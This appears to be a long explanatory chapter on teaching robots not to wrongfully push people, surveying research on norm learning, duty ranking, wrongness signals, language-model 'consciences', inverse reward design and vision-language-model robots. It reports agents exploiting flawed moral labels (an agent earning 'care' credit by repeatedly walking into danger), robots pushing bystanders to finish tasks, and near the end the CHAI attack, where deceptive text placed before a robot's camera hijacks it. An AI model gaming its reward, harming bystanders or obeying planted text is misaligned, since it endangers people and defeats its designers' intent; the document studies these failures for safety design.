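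Their learner applies a cautious rule. If every demonstrator took the same action in a given state, the learner treats that action as obligatory. If they took different actions, it permits all of them. In both cases, it forbids every other action.

To test it, Scheutz and Little recorded 1,000 trips to the shopping baskets by a demonstrator, another trained agent that lost 50 points for each violation. The learner found a single obligatory action in 278 (80%) of the 349 squares where it had a decision to make. With so few choices left, it completed the task nearly every time from the start of training, while an agent without the constraints needed about 1,500 attempts to become reliable. The constrained learner broke no norms during training. In the full shopping task, an ordinary learner sometimes committed more than 50 violations per attempt early on.

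The learner also inferred broader duties, such as having a basket at some point and paying before leaving, by comparing the points where different trips crossed. Some of the duties it inferred for single squares are only habits, though. If a demonstrator always turns left at the lettuce, the learner treats that turn as obligatory, and Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an "obligatory" action may simply be the efficient one.

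The method does not handle the case of a child in danger well. If no demonstrator ever pushed anyone, pushing is forbidden, even to save a child. If one demonstrator did push a shopper to save a child, pushing would become permitted in that state. In the basket task, the state was only the robot's position on the grid, so the robot would be permitted to push anyone in its way whenever it was on that square. A richer state would avoid this mistake, but the robot would then meet many more states that nobody had demonstrated. In an unfamiliar state, every action counts as forbidden, and the robot has not learned how to get out. Scheutz and Little list this as a limitation and suggest that the broader duties, or a general-purpose AI model, might help.

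### A delivery robot on a narrow bridge

In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Lisa Dargasz built a system that learns from corrections how to rank duties. Her simulated robot has to carry a package across a river by a narrow bridge. People also cross the bridge, and the robot might push them into the water if it runs into them. Another person strolls along the far shore and falls in at a dangerous spot. Anyone in the water drowns after a while unless the robot pulls them out.

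The robot reasons with default rules, which hold unless something overrides them. "There is a person on the bridge" supports a duty not to push, and "there is a person in the water" supports a duty to rescue. At each step, the robot does the following:

1. It reads which of these facts are true.
2. It collects the duties they support.
3. It checks whether any single action satisfies all of those duties.
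4. If none does, it drops the duty with lower priority, or chooses at random if it has not yet learned a priority.
5. If a duty to rescue remains, a neural network trained for rescues takes control. Otherwise the delivery network steers, and a filter removes any action likely to push someone.

The robot starts with no rules. A "moral judge", which could be a person or a program, watches it. When the robot goes wrong, the judge names the duty it neglected and the fact behind that duty. If the robot waits for someone on the bridge while another person is drowning, for example, the judge replies, in effect, "rescue, because there is a person in the water". The robot adds that rule if it is missing and ranks it above the rule it acted on.

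Dargasz used a program as the judge, which always ranked rescuing above not pushing. After 100 episodes of correction, the robot had learned both rules and their order. She then compared it with an agent trained by ethical embedding, which calculates the smallest weight at which the most ethical policy earns the most reward. She trained that agent at a weight of 3.45, slightly below the 3.56 she had calculated as necessary for every state.

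| Over 1,000 episodes | Reason-based robot | Ethical embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Packages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Rescues | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

Both robots rescued someone in every episode that called for it. The embedding agent carried out more rescues because it had learned where the stroller would fall and went there to wait. The reason-based robot interrupted its delivery only when someone was in the water, and it often finished before anyone fell in.

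All 44 pushes came in the 44 episodes where the robot detected a conflict between its duties, so it did what the judge had taught it. The embedding agent pushed nobody on the same bridge. It had learned that it could let the person on the bridge take one more step and still reach the swimmer in time.

The embedding agent's knowledge was specific to one map. On a map with two bridges, Dargasz moved the dangerous spot from the shore to a bridge, and both robots then failed at most rescues. The reason-based robot kept heading for the old spot and rescued people in 99 of the 396 episodes that needed a rescue, while the embedding agent did so in 61 of 791. Dargasz repaired the reason-based robot by retraining only its rescue network, but the embedding agent needed a new weight and complete retraining.

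In another test, a person stood permanently on one of two bridges, and Dargasz trained the delivery network with the filter switched off. The network learned to go straight through the person. When she switched the filter on, it kept trying the blocked bridge and made no deliveries in 1,000 episodes. After she retrained it with the filter on, it used the other bridge every time. A store robot that learned its errands before a ban on pushing was added could get stuck behind a shopper in the same way.

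Both systems also put every moral duty above the task, and Dargasz questions whether they should. In one layout, a person was stuck in the water but in no danger of drowning. A slightly longer route would have let the robot deliver the package on its way to help. Both robots took the shorter route and left the package for later. The embedding agent even steered around the delivery square when it was right next to the square, because delivering the package would have ended the episode before it could rescue the person.

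### Whether the push on the bridge was justified

Dargasz claims that a robot which pushes one person off the bridge to rescue another is arguably using sound moral reasoning, and that this makes its conduct justifiable. Her claim assumes that the judge does not know how long the swimmer can stay afloat or how likely a collision is to knock anyone in, in which case she thinks putting the rescue first is a defensible policy.

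The claim is somewhat persuasive. Most people would accept bumping into a bystander to reach a drowning person, and they would be appalled by a robot that let somebody drown to avoid a bump. But a push on this bridge is much worse than a bump, because it can put a second person in the same danger as the first.

She also tested the robot in a version with chance, where a collision knocks the person off the bridge half the time and a swimmer has a 10% chance of drowning at each step. Over 1,000 episodes that each started in the middle of the conflict, the robot pushed people in 456 times and completed 761 rescues. When she raised the chance of drowning to 30%, it pushed people in 450 times and completed only 413 rescues. The robot ranked its duties the same way in both cases because the ranking doesn't depend on probabilities. Dargasz argues that the reasoning remains sound as long as the judge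 doesn't know the odds, though she accepts that the result at 30% may turn people against the ranking.

A rough calculation suggests that the push was often a bad choice even for a robot that cares only about saving lives. Suppose the rescue takes five steps and pulling out a person the robot has knocked in takes one. If nobody falls in, the push saves the time the robot would have spent waiting. If somebody does, the robot spends a step pulling them out, during which that person might drown. At a 10% chance of drowning per step, the expected number of deaths after a push is 0.5 × (1 − 0.9^5) + 0.5 × (1 − 0.9^6 + 0.1), or about 0.49.

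| Expected deaths | 10% chance of drowning per step | 30% chance of drowning per step |
|---|---|---|
| Push at once | 0.49 | 1.01 |
| Wait one step | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Wait two steps | 0.52 | 0.92 |

At 10%, pushing is slightly worse than waiting one step and slightly better than waiting two. At 30%, pushing is worse however long the wait, because the swimmer will probably drown anyway and the push endangers someone else. So the push could be right if the person on the bridge was slow to move and the swimmer was fairly likely to last long enough to be rescued. A fixed priority can't vary with these conditions. Not knowing the odds doesn't support this particular order either, because a judge who knows nothing about either danger has no more reason to discount the risk to the person on the bridge than the risk to the swimmer.

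The conflict also depends on how Dargasz defines the duty to rescue. Her robot fulfils it only by taking the action its rescue network selects, and she trained that network to be as fast as possible. Any pause therefore breaches the duty, and the two duties conflict whenever a person is in the way of the fastest route. If the duty were to reach the swimmer in time, waiting a step would have satisfied both duties in the original experiment, and the robot would have had no reason to push.

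The case of the child and the shelf supports her conclusion better. In that case, the delay would certainly be too long, and pushing a healthy shopper would not put them under the shelf. A designer could therefore accept that rescue sometimes outranks the duty not to push, but still require the robot to check that pushing would save time it needs and that the shopper can withstand the push.

### Testing agents against a ranking

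Experiments with one bridge cannot show how well training methods follow rankings in general. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 98 small grid worlds, most of them variations on the trolley problem. In one, a trolley is heading for five people. The agent can do nothing, pull a lever that sends the trolley towards three others, or push a bystander onto the track, which kills the bystander and saves the five. Its task is only to reach a green square, which earns it 100 points, minus 1 for each step.

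A "morality chain" ranks the norms for each test, and a policy gets a score between 0 and 1 on each norm. Rosen and colleagues combine these scores with weights that imitate a strict ranking. The lowest norm has a weight of 1. For each higher norm, they add up the weights of all lower norms, add 1, and divide by the smallest difference in scores that they want to count. If that difference is 0.01, two norms have weights of 200 and 1.

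| Choice | Deaths | Score if avoiding personal harm ranks first | Score if minimising deaths ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

In the table, changing the order of the norms reverses the verdict on the push. The lower-ranked norm can also have little effect on the score. When avoiding personal harm ranks first, an agent that lets five people die scores almost as well as one that limits the deaths to three.

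Under the same formula, the three ranks in the store would have weights of 20,200 for the child's safety, 200 for not pushing and 1 for the errand. A 1% danger to the child would count for 202 points, just enough to justify a push, while a 0.9% danger would count for about 182 and would not. The smallest difference worth counting therefore acts as the threshold in threshold deontology, even though it looks like a technical setting.

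Rosen and colleagues trained agents with several methods and report scores for 14 combinations of scenario and ranking. The four combinations below all allow pushing. The "fixed penalty" method multiplies the moral cost by a number chosen by an expert and subtracts the result from the reward. The two methods listed after it are designed to keep the moral cost under a limit.

| Scenario (top norm) | Task reward only | Fixed penalty | Constrained policy optimisation | Adjustable penalty | Random actions |
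|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push only (no personal harm) | 0.520 | 0.889 | 0.764 | 0.520 | 0.508 |
| Push or lever (no personal harm) | 0.413 | 0.931 | 0.704 | 0.347 | 0.467 |
| Push or lever (fewest people harmed) | 0.163 | 0.946 | 0.873 | 0.037 | 0.249 |
| Push or self-sacrifice (no personal harm) | 0.071 | 0.977 | 0.792 | 0.266 | 0.818 |

The fixed penalty came first in all 14 combinations. A well-chosen weighted sum thus followed the rankings better than methods built for constraints, which is encouraging for designers who would rather keep a single reward. However, an expert had to choose the weights, and the adjustable penalty, which is supposed to spare designers that work, often did worse than random actions.

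Another weakness of the measure is that a high score can reflect incompetence. In the self-sacrifice scenario, an agent that moved at random outscored constrained policy optimisation, presumably because it seldom managed to push anyone. A household robot could likewise avoid pushing shoppers only because it was too clumsy.

The cost that Rosen and colleagues supply for training counts only the first violation of a norm such as "do not push" in each episode. Later pushes add nothing to it unless they cause a harm covered by another norm. An agent trained on that cost alone would have no reason to behave better after its first push. The benchmark also requires every norm to have a different rank, and Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes tragic dilemmas, in which two duties matter equally.

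### What people accept

A designer, a judge or a demonstrator sets the order of duties in every system so far. Surveys can at least show which orders other people would accept. Robohub's *What should a robot do?* (2014) describes a pilot survey about a robot that delivers office mail and meets someone at an elevator with room for only one of them. Its twelve versions vary whether the person is carrying nothing, carrying heavy things or using a wheelchair, whether the person is inside the elevator or waiting for it, and whether the mail is urgent. Respondents ranked four things the robot could do: yield, stand still without speaking, tell the person to get out, or explain its errand and ask whether the person is in a hurry.

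For ordinary mail, respondents wanted the robot to yield to everyone and rated refusing to yield as the worst response. For urgent mail, they preferred the conversation in every version, including those with a wheelchair, and rated doing nothing as the worst. The researchers then trained a robot to choose the responses that people favoured.

Only eight people answered, so the survey is weak evidence of what the public thinks. The hospital robot goes from asking to using the air-horn when its task is urgent, whereas the elevator respondents thought urgency gave the robot a reason to speak up but left the decision with the person. Nobody asked them about a horn or a push, or about an emergency with no time to talk.

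Queue-jumping is closer to the case of the last carton, because it also takes something from a person who was there first. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people whether it was acceptable to cut in line in everyday settings such as a deli or an airport. Almost everyone knows the rule against cutting, but participants allowed exceptions depending on the setting and the person's reason for cutting. The researchers argued that people sometimes apply the rule, sometimes weigh the consequences and sometimes consider what the others in the line would agree to. They modelled these judgements using preferences that can change with the circumstances, rather than a single fixed ranking.

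Agreement among the people in line may be the most useful of these ideas for the store case. A shopper who would object to being shoved for somebody else's milk might well agree, if she had time to think about it, that a robot should push her aside to save a child. But cutting in line involves no force, so agreeing that someone may cut for a good reason does not mean agreeing to be shoved.

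## How a robot could tell which contact is wrong

A penalty, a ban and a ranking of duties all need a wrongness signal, a measurement the robot uses to identify wrong acts. So far, the store model has recorded every push correctly. A real robot has cameras, a microphone and perhaps a switch in its bumper, and none of these detects wrongness directly. If the signal misses a shove, the robot loses no reward for it, even with a penalty weight of 1,000.

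### What the signal has to track

Contact is the easiest thing to measure, but it is a poor guide.

| Act | Contact | Force | Agreement | What the shopper loses | Wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoving the shopper away from the shelf | Yes | High | No | Balance and her place | Yes |
| Brushing past in a crowd | Yes | Slight | Implied by joining a crowd | Almost nothing | No |
| Tapping her on the shoulder | Yes | Slight | Allowed by custom | A moment's attention | Usually not |
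| Rolling a trolley at her | Not with the robot | Possibly high | No | Balance and her place | Yes |
| Blocking her until she moves | No | None | No | Her place | Yes |

If the robot used a bumper switch and classified all contact as wrong, it would be mistaken in every row except the first. It would do better by measuring force, but would still miss the case where it blocks the shopper until she gives up. Loss to others is also an unreliable test on its own, because a customer who reaches the last carton first deprives everyone else of it and does nothing wrong.

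Agreement fits all five rows of the table, but it fails as a test if the shopper steps backwards into a robot that is standing still. She did not agree to the collision, and it may hurt, but the robot could not have foreseen it. In the five acts listed, the robot can foresee what will happen.

These cases suggest a definition. A robot wrongfully pushes someone if all of the following are true:

- It hurts them or makes them give up their place by physical means, such as its arm, a trolley or its own bulk in the aisle.
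- It could have foreseen this and avoided it with ordinary care.
- They had not agreed to it.

This definition allows a tap on the shoulder because the shopper can ignore it and stay where she is. Emergencies such as the child and the falling shelf may be exceptions. The definition covers only pushes, so the robot would need a separate rule against lying to stop it from falsely shouting about a fire to make people leave the shelf.

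### What force limits leave open

Force has the most detailed published limits of the things the signal has to track. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, the 2025 industrial standard ISO 10218-2 limits both force and pressure, and distinguishes clamping a person in place from pushing someone who can move away. The distinction would matter in the store because a robot could pin a shopper against the shelf.

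DIN, the German standards body, notes that the ISO 10218 standards cover industrial environments only. A separate standard, ISO 13482, covers personal care robots. When ISO (2014) published it, there were no exhaustive, internationally recognised limits for pain or injury in collisions. The revised version addresses the conditions for physical contact between people and robots, but in 2026 iTeh's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* still listed it as unpublished.

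Morgenstein, Jiao and Sentis (2023), in *Learning Contact-based Navigation in Crowds*, used an industrial limit to train a simulated robot that may touch people to get past them. They argue that a robot that stops suddenly in a crowd can trip people and do more harm than a gentle collision. Their robot learned to follow a route while disturbing people as little as possible. They measured disturbance as the force of a contact divided by 130 newtons, roughly the weight of 13 kilograms, which an earlier ISO specification gives as the average pain threshold for the lower leg.

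Morgenstein and colleagues counted a trial as a success if no contact exceeded the threshold. The robot succeeded in 96% of trials with fewer than one person per square metre, 90% with exactly one, and 73% with more. By this measure, a robot that leaned on the shopper with 100 newtons until she gave way would also succeed, although its training would give it some reason to press less hard. The researchers also planned to test a real robot among people who would press a clicker whenever they felt uncomfortable, which would come much closer to measuring consent.

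In *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot*, Cruz-Maya (2020) trained Pepper, a small humanoid robot, to ask a person blocking it to move by reaching for their hand. He intended this for places such as a noisy cocktail party, where people in the way cannot hear a robot speak. Earlier research had found that people touch hands and shoulders to get someone's attention, and Pepper was too short to reach a shoulder.

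A robot that could tell which contact is wrong would have a better option with the silent shopper. It could ask, get no answer, tap her hand, stand by while she moves, and take the carton. If noticing the silence takes no time and each other action takes one step, the trip lasts four steps and returns 16. Waiting returns 14, so the tap cuts the value gap from 4 to 2. A signal that classed all contact as wrong would rule out the tap and leave the robot with a stronger reason to shove.

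Pressure without contact is harder to judge. In a demonstration in *Minimally-intrusive Navigation in Dense Crowds with Integrated Macro and Micro-level Dynamics* (2023), a robot kept signalling its intended path until two pedestrians widened the gap between them. Whether this was a polite request or closer to blocking depends on whether they could comfortably have stayed where they were, and a force sensor could not tell the difference because it would read zero either way.

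### Copying what people usually do

One way to get a signal that covers more than force is to compare the robot with people. Wu and Lin assume that most people behave ethically whatever they are trying to achieve. A designer could therefore record people walking around a shopping district, which is cheaper than collecting demonstrations of the errand itself. Their method, ethics shaping, uses such records to adjust the robot's reward:

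1. It estimates how likely a person is to take each action in each state.
2. It compares this with the robot's current probability of taking the action.
3. If the robot takes the action more often than people do, and people's probability is below a threshold close to zero, it subtracts a penalty.
4. If the robot takes the action less often than people do, and people's probability is above a high threshold, it adds a bonus.
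5. Otherwise, it leaves the reward alone.

The size of the adjustment is a chosen weight times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. To calculate the divergence, one divides the robot's probability for each action by the human probability, takes the logarithm, multiplies it by the robot's probability, and adds up the results for all actions.

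Suppose the records show three people asking a shopper to move and one person pushing. Wu and Lin set the confidence in each record at 0.95, so each extra time people chose an action makes it 19 times as likely. Asking has two more records than pushing, so the estimated odds against pushing are 361 to 1, or a probability of about 0.3%. If the robot pushes on 70% of trips, its divergence from this estimate is about 3.5, and with a weight of 5 it loses 17.6 points for each push.

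As the robot improves, the penalty shrinks. When the robot pushes on 8% of trips, the penalty for a push is only about 1 point, which equals the value gap in the ordinary aisle. Below that rate, the penalty no longer outweighs the gain from pushing. The bonus for asking would help, but it shrinks in the same way. A designer who wants no pushes could use the human records to decide which acts are wrong and then apply a fixed penalty.

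Wu and Lin tested the method in Grab a Milk, where the reward is 20 for the milk and −1 for every other step. The robot starts in one corner of a 10-by-10 grid, and the milk is in the opposite corner. Sixteen babies are in the room, five of them crying. Moving onto a baby's square comforts the baby if it is crying and hurts it if it is quiet. The babies do not affect the task reward.

With ethics shaping, the robot learned to cross fewer quiet babies and comfort more crying ones. It helped more babies than the people in the data did, because it could plan a whole route around them.

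However, Wu and Lin simulated the people in the data, using a random walk that avoided quiet babies and comforted adjacent crying ones, each with a probability of 0.95. The experiment shows that a robot can learn a rule that someone has put into the data, but not that records of real shoppers contain the right rules. The task is also easier than the store errand, where the signal has to outweigh a value gap. The grid has 48,620 shortest routes, all with the same task reward, so a robot can often avoid a quiet baby by choosing another route of equal length.

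Rare conduct is not always wrong. Few customers stop to wipe up a spill, so ethics shaping could penalise a robot for doing it. If most customers walked past a lost child, the robot would not learn from the data to stop either.

### Learning right and wrong from stories

Stories describe both good and bad behaviour, and they often make clear which is which. Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, used a classifier trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic in which Goofus always behaves badly and Gallant always behaves well. The classifier takes a sentence describing an act and produces one score for how acceptable the act is and another for how unacceptable it is. It had correctly labelled up to 90% of examples from the comic, and 83% and 85% of those in two other collections of text.

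They built three small text worlds and tried three methods of using the scores. Two of these methods multiplied the reward, one by the acceptable score and the other by the difference between the two scores. The third left the reward unchanged and adjusted the agent's choice of action.

In one world, a superhero has to stop a bank robbery, and beating up an informant and shooting the robber is quicker than persuading them. An agent trained only on the task tended to choose the violent route. The agents with changed rewards almost always took the peaceful route, and the agent with adjusted choices usually did. In another world, a post office clerk loses points by stopping to help customers. Only the agent with adjusted choices kept helping, and it scored about 40% of the highest observed task score.

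Multiplying the task reward by the difference between the classifier's acceptable and unacceptable scores could reward the robot for pushing the shopper. The step in which it pushes earns −1. If the acceptable score is 2 points lower than the unacceptable score, the product is −1 × −2 = 2, so the robot would gain 2 points because the classifier had correctly identified the push as wrong. Subtracting a penalty avoids this.

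The classifier also made surprising judgements. Al Nahian and colleagues paid people online to describe each act in their own words and kept three descriptions per act. The table gives average scores.

| Act | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 |
| Make fun of others | 0.324 | 0.202 |
| Shoot robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 |
| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 |

On these scores, walking south is worse than shooting someone. The agents could still learn to behave better overall because they saw many acts, but the wording of the descriptions affected what they learned. With two of the three sets of descriptions, a superhero agent strongly preferred peaceful acts, while with the third it mixed peaceful and violent ones. A store robot with this classifier would rely on its own software to write the descriptions, and it might treat "I moved past the shopper" and "I shoved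 the shopper" differently even if both described the same push.

### Using a language model as a conscience

Larger language models are trained on far more text than one comic. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) tested one as an "artificial conscience" in 25 text adventure games from the 1980s. A team spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' code and labelling the moral choices, from theft to helping strangers. Even on the routes human experts took, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

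Hendrycks and colleagues used a model trained on examples of everyday morality in two ways. The first method subtracted 0.5 from the reward after each act the model classed as immoral. The second left the reward alone but subtracted 10 from the agent's estimate of such an act's value when it chose what to do, which effectively banned the act. They also repeated both methods with the human labels in place of the model. In the table, a higher immorality score means more or worse harm to others.

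| What changed | Source of moral judgement | Immorality | Game completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Rewards | Language model | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Choice of action | Language model | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Rewards | Human labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Choice of action | Human labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |

Changing the choice of action worked better with either source, but the comparison is not quite fair, since a deduction of 10 is much larger than one of 0.5. Changing the reward has the advantage that the system can judge an act after seeing what it led to. For example, rolling a trolley down an empty aisle looks harmless until the shopper steps out.

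The quality of the signal mattered more than the method. Changing the choice of action cut immorality by 39% when the language model supplied the signal, and by 96% when accurate labels did. (The paper's text gives 64% for the language model, which does not match its table.) The language model was right on only 63.4% of a hard set of moral questions, and current models would probably do better.

Later studies, including the one by Ammanabrolu and colleagues, replaced this conscience with newer ones. In *Patronus*, Sagar used a language model to label acts in five of the games under headings such as care, fairness and loyalty. The model labelled everything three times, with closely matching results. But when Sagar checked 150 of the labels himself, he fully agreed with only 70.7% and rejected 19.3% outright. A model can evidently repeat its mistakes, so a designer cannot test a signal just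 by running the same model again.

His agents collected about a third as many bad marks per unit of progress as agents trained on points alone. But he measured this with the same labels that had shaped their behaviour, so any error in the labels also distorted the test.

### Counting what other people lose

*Be Considerate*, by Alamdari and colleagues, describes a method that penalises an agent for worsening other people's prospects. A more basic version also rewards the agent for improving them. Its final reward includes the return that others can expect from then on, multiplied by a "caring coefficient". When this coefficient is zero, the agent is selfish, and as it rises, the agent gives up more for others.

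In one of their experiments, two agents each have to make a box in a workshop with only one key. If the first agent leaves with the key, the second scores −123. Returning the key lowers the first agent's score by 1 point and raises the second's to −33, a gain of 90. The first agent therefore returns the key if the coefficient is above 1/90, or about 0.011. If the coefficient is above 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first.

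Giving others a little weight helped a lot in that example, but giving them too much can hurt third parties. In another example, one agent's garden lies on the shortest path to an exit. The acting agent walks around the garden when its coefficient for the gardener is 1. If the coefficient is 10, it spends 50 points on a fence, which forces a third agent to take the long way too.

In the store, the basic version could miss the shove entirely because it evaluates the shopper's prospects after the robot has finished. By then her discomfort may be over, and she can still buy milk from the same shelf. Another version avoids this by counting what happens to others while the agent is acting, but it still needs a model of the shopper in which being shoved bothers her.

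Penalizing the robot for other people's losses can also discourage fair conduct. Suppose the last carton of milk is worth 20 points to both the robot's owner and the shopper, and the robot gets there first. With a coefficient of 2, taking the carton would subtract 40 points for the shopper's loss, so the robot would leave without the milk. A more accurate estimate of her loss would not help, because the penalty doesn't depend on who got there first.

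Alamdari and colleagues do not try to work out how to get a realistic model of other people's interests, and they acknowledge that different people's rewards may be on different scales. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) offers the shortcut of assuming that others get some of the same rewards as the agent. The store robot loses only time when somebody shoves it, so this assumption would make a shove seem no worse than a one-step delay.

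### How a reward maximiser finds the errors

Even a 5% error rate in the signal can be too high, because a reward maximiser will exploit acts that the signal clears by mistake, just as it exploits acts that a designer forgot to penalise.

Suppose there are 20 ways to get past the shopper that are all quicker than asking and all wrong, and the signal mistakenly clears each one 5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it clears at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A robot that picked one of the 20 at random would pick a cleared one only 5% of the time, but a robot that searches for the best return will find a cleared one whenever it exists. With 100 ways, the chance that at least one is cleared rises to 99.4%.

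To bring the chance of at least one error across 20 ways down to 5%, the designer would need an error rate of about 0.26% for each. Two checks, each with a 5% error rate, would be enough if their errors were independent, because both would then fail on the same act only 0.25% of the time. But two language models trained on much the same text may both overlook a basket rolling into somebody's legs.

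If the errors were perfectly correlated, the signal would either clear all 20 ways or catch them all, and the chance would stay at 5%. But in those 5% of cases, the robot could use any of the 20 ways on the shopper. This would happen with a signal that fails to recognise somebody in a wheelchair as a person.

Sagar found a real example in the game *Enchanter*. When the player tries to enter a dangerous area, the game blocks the move and prints a warning. The language model labelled these warnings as acts of care by the player, so an agent could earn credit for care by repeatedly trying to walk into danger. One of his agents did this more than the others. Its average care score was 2.65 across all five games, but 0.0025 across the other four when *Enchanter* was excluded.

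Errors that class acceptable actions as wrong are easier to notice, as is a penalty weight that is too large. If the signal classed asking a shopper to move as wrong, the robot would wait or go home.

### Treating the reward as incomplete

The robot could treat its reward and its wrongness signal as imperfect evidence of what the designer wanted, instead of taking both at face value as it has so far. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) develops this idea. In the paper, a robot infers which goals would have led a designer to write this particular reward for the places she had in mind. In one example, the designer thinks only of grass and dirt paths, and the robot later encounters lava. The robot does not assume that lava is safe, because the reward was never meant to cover it.

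The designer of the store robot might have tested it only in empty aisles. There, the robot would behave the same whether the correct penalty for a push was 50 points or none, so it can't learn anything about pushing from the missing penalty. Suppose it considers penalties of 0, 5 and 50 equally likely to be correct. The average is 18.3, which is enough to prevent pushing in the ordinary aisle and with the silent shopper, but not for the last carton, where the gap is 20. A cautious robot that assumed a penalty of 50 would not push for the last carton either, but it would still push on the urgent errand, where the gap is 200.

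The inference changes if the designer tested the robot in crowded aisles. If she had seen it push people and minded, she would presumably have changed the reward, so the missing penalty is some evidence that she did not mind or was not watching. The robot also cannot be uncertain about whether pushing matters unless its software has a concept of pushing and treats it as something that might matter.

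A robot that is uncertain about its goal can also ask a person. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues (2016) described what researchers now call an assistance game, in which a person and a robot share a goal that only the person knows. The robot learns about the goal from what the person does, including their answers to its questions.

Suppose the shopper is still reading a label in front of the last carton, so the robot has one spare step to message its owner. The robot assigns a 10% probability to the owner accepting a push and a 90% probability that a push should carry a 50-point penalty.

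- Pushing without asking returns 18 − 0.9 × 50 = −27 on average.
- Leaving returns −2.
- Messaging the owner first returns 0.1 × 17 + 0.9 × (−3) = −1.

The robot therefore asks. With these numbers, asking is the best option whenever the chance that a push is acceptable is between 5% and about 97%.

### When moral theories disagree

Even a well-informed designer may be unsure which moral theory is right. Under one theory, only the benefits of the push might matter, while another might forbid it. Suppose the designer is 95% confident in the first and 5% confident in the second. For the last carton, pushing scores 20 points higher than leaving under the first theory, or 19 after weighting by confidence. If a push scores −10 under the second theory, the weighted objection is 0.5, and the robot pushes. If it scores −1,000, the weighted objection is 50, and the robot leaves. The decision depends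 on how the two theories' units compare, which neither theory specifies.

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) proposes voting as a way around this and tests it on simple versions of the trolley problem. One of its methods divides each theory's scores by how much they typically vary, so that a theory doesn't gain influence just by using bigger numbers. With only two options, the robot then follows the theory in which the designer has more confidence, and pushes. This solves the problem of units, but anyone who thinks even a 5% chance of a serious wrong should count for a lot will not like the result.

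Their other method gives each theory a limited number of votes and trains an agent for that theory to learn when to use them. The agent for a theory concerned only with pushing could abstain on which aisle to take and save its votes for the last carton. But this method can miss a compromise that is no agent's first choice, such as asking the shopper if she would give up the carton.

### Whom to ask, and when asking fails

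In the assistance game, the robot uses the owner's answer to learn what the owner wants. If the owner does not care about the shopper and replies "go ahead", the robot becomes certain that it should push. It has learned its goal correctly, but the shopper has not agreed to be pushed, and the owner, who can accept going without milk, cannot accept a bruise on the shopper's behalf.

It makes more sense to ask each person about what is theirs to decide. The owner can say whether another brand would do or whether the errand can wait. Store staff can say whether robots may use a crowded aisle. Only the shopper can agree to the robot touching her or taking her place.

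The robot may do as well by asking the shopper for the carton, without pushing her, as by messaging the owner. The store model assumed that she always takes the last carton, but suppose one shopper in ten would give it up if asked politely. The robot's return is 17 if she agrees and −3 if she refuses, so the average is −1, the same as for messaging the owner.

Asking fails in several situations. There may be no time, as with the child and the falling shelf. The shopper may not hear, and her silence does not mean yes. A robot that repeats the question every few seconds while standing in her way is pressuring her rather than asking, because she can get rid of it only by giving in.

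A robot can also stop asking too soon. In the example with the owner, it no longer asks once it is more than about 97% sure that a push is acceptable. If it starts with no opinion and estimates the chance as (yes answers + 1) ÷ (all answers + 2), a standard formula, it reaches that point after 29 yeses in a row. The next shopper may be frail or may object, but the robot will not find out before pushing. If it treats each shopper's agreement as covering only that shopper, it has to ask the thirtieth shopper too.

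## Household robots run by vision-language models

The remedies described so far assume that the robot compares its options by score, either while shopping or during training. A household robot built in 2026 may not calculate any scores while it shops. When its owner says "Get me a carton of milk", large neural networks turn those words and the camera images into movement.

### From an instruction to a movement

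Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 splits the work of controlling a robot between two networks (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, 2026). One, the planner, is a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text. It talks to people, breaks an errand into steps and tracks progress. The other, a vision-language-action model, or action model for short, turns camera images and a command such as "pick up the milk" into motor movements.

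Hansen and Xu (2026) explain in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that developers register the action model, navigation software and other controls as tools, and the planner calls whichever tool the next step needs. More traditional safety systems operate beneath the planner and the action model. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) mentions collision avoidance, and a shopping robot would also need limits on speed and force.

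In the ordinary aisle, each layer has its own job and its own way of failing the shopper.

| Layer | What it should do | How the shopper could still get pushed |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Notice the shopper and have the robot ask her to move | It skips the request and commands "pick up the milk" |
| Action model | Reach for the carton once the shelf is clear | It reaches through the space where she is standing |
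| Safety system | Slow or stop the robot near a person | It fails to detect her, or allows contact below its force limit |

Some systems divide the work less strictly. In *VoLo* (2026), the action model is one of several tools, and the planner can switch between them while the robot is moving. The planner can also hold the robot still mid-task when it needs more time to reason. A robot that paused behind the shopper would at least not roll into her during that time.

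### Task pressure without a reward

Without a task reward in the aisle, a penalty weight has no value gap to exceed. The pressure to get the milk comes most obviously from the instruction. "Get milk, and hurry" indicates that time matters but omits the shopper, as the task reward did.

Instructions can also come from strangers. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes an attack called CHAI, which hijacks robots by placing deceptive text where their cameras will see it. A prankster could tape a note to the shelf telling robots to push through.

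The planner's check on its own progress may also lead the robot to use force. Hansen and Xu's model sorts video frames into five levels of task completion so that a robot can adjust its actions or retry a failed step, and it is 57.4% accurate. A robot waiting behind the silent shopper makes no progress on a scale that measures only how close it is to having the milk. If the planner treats the delay as a failed step, it may try something more forceful.

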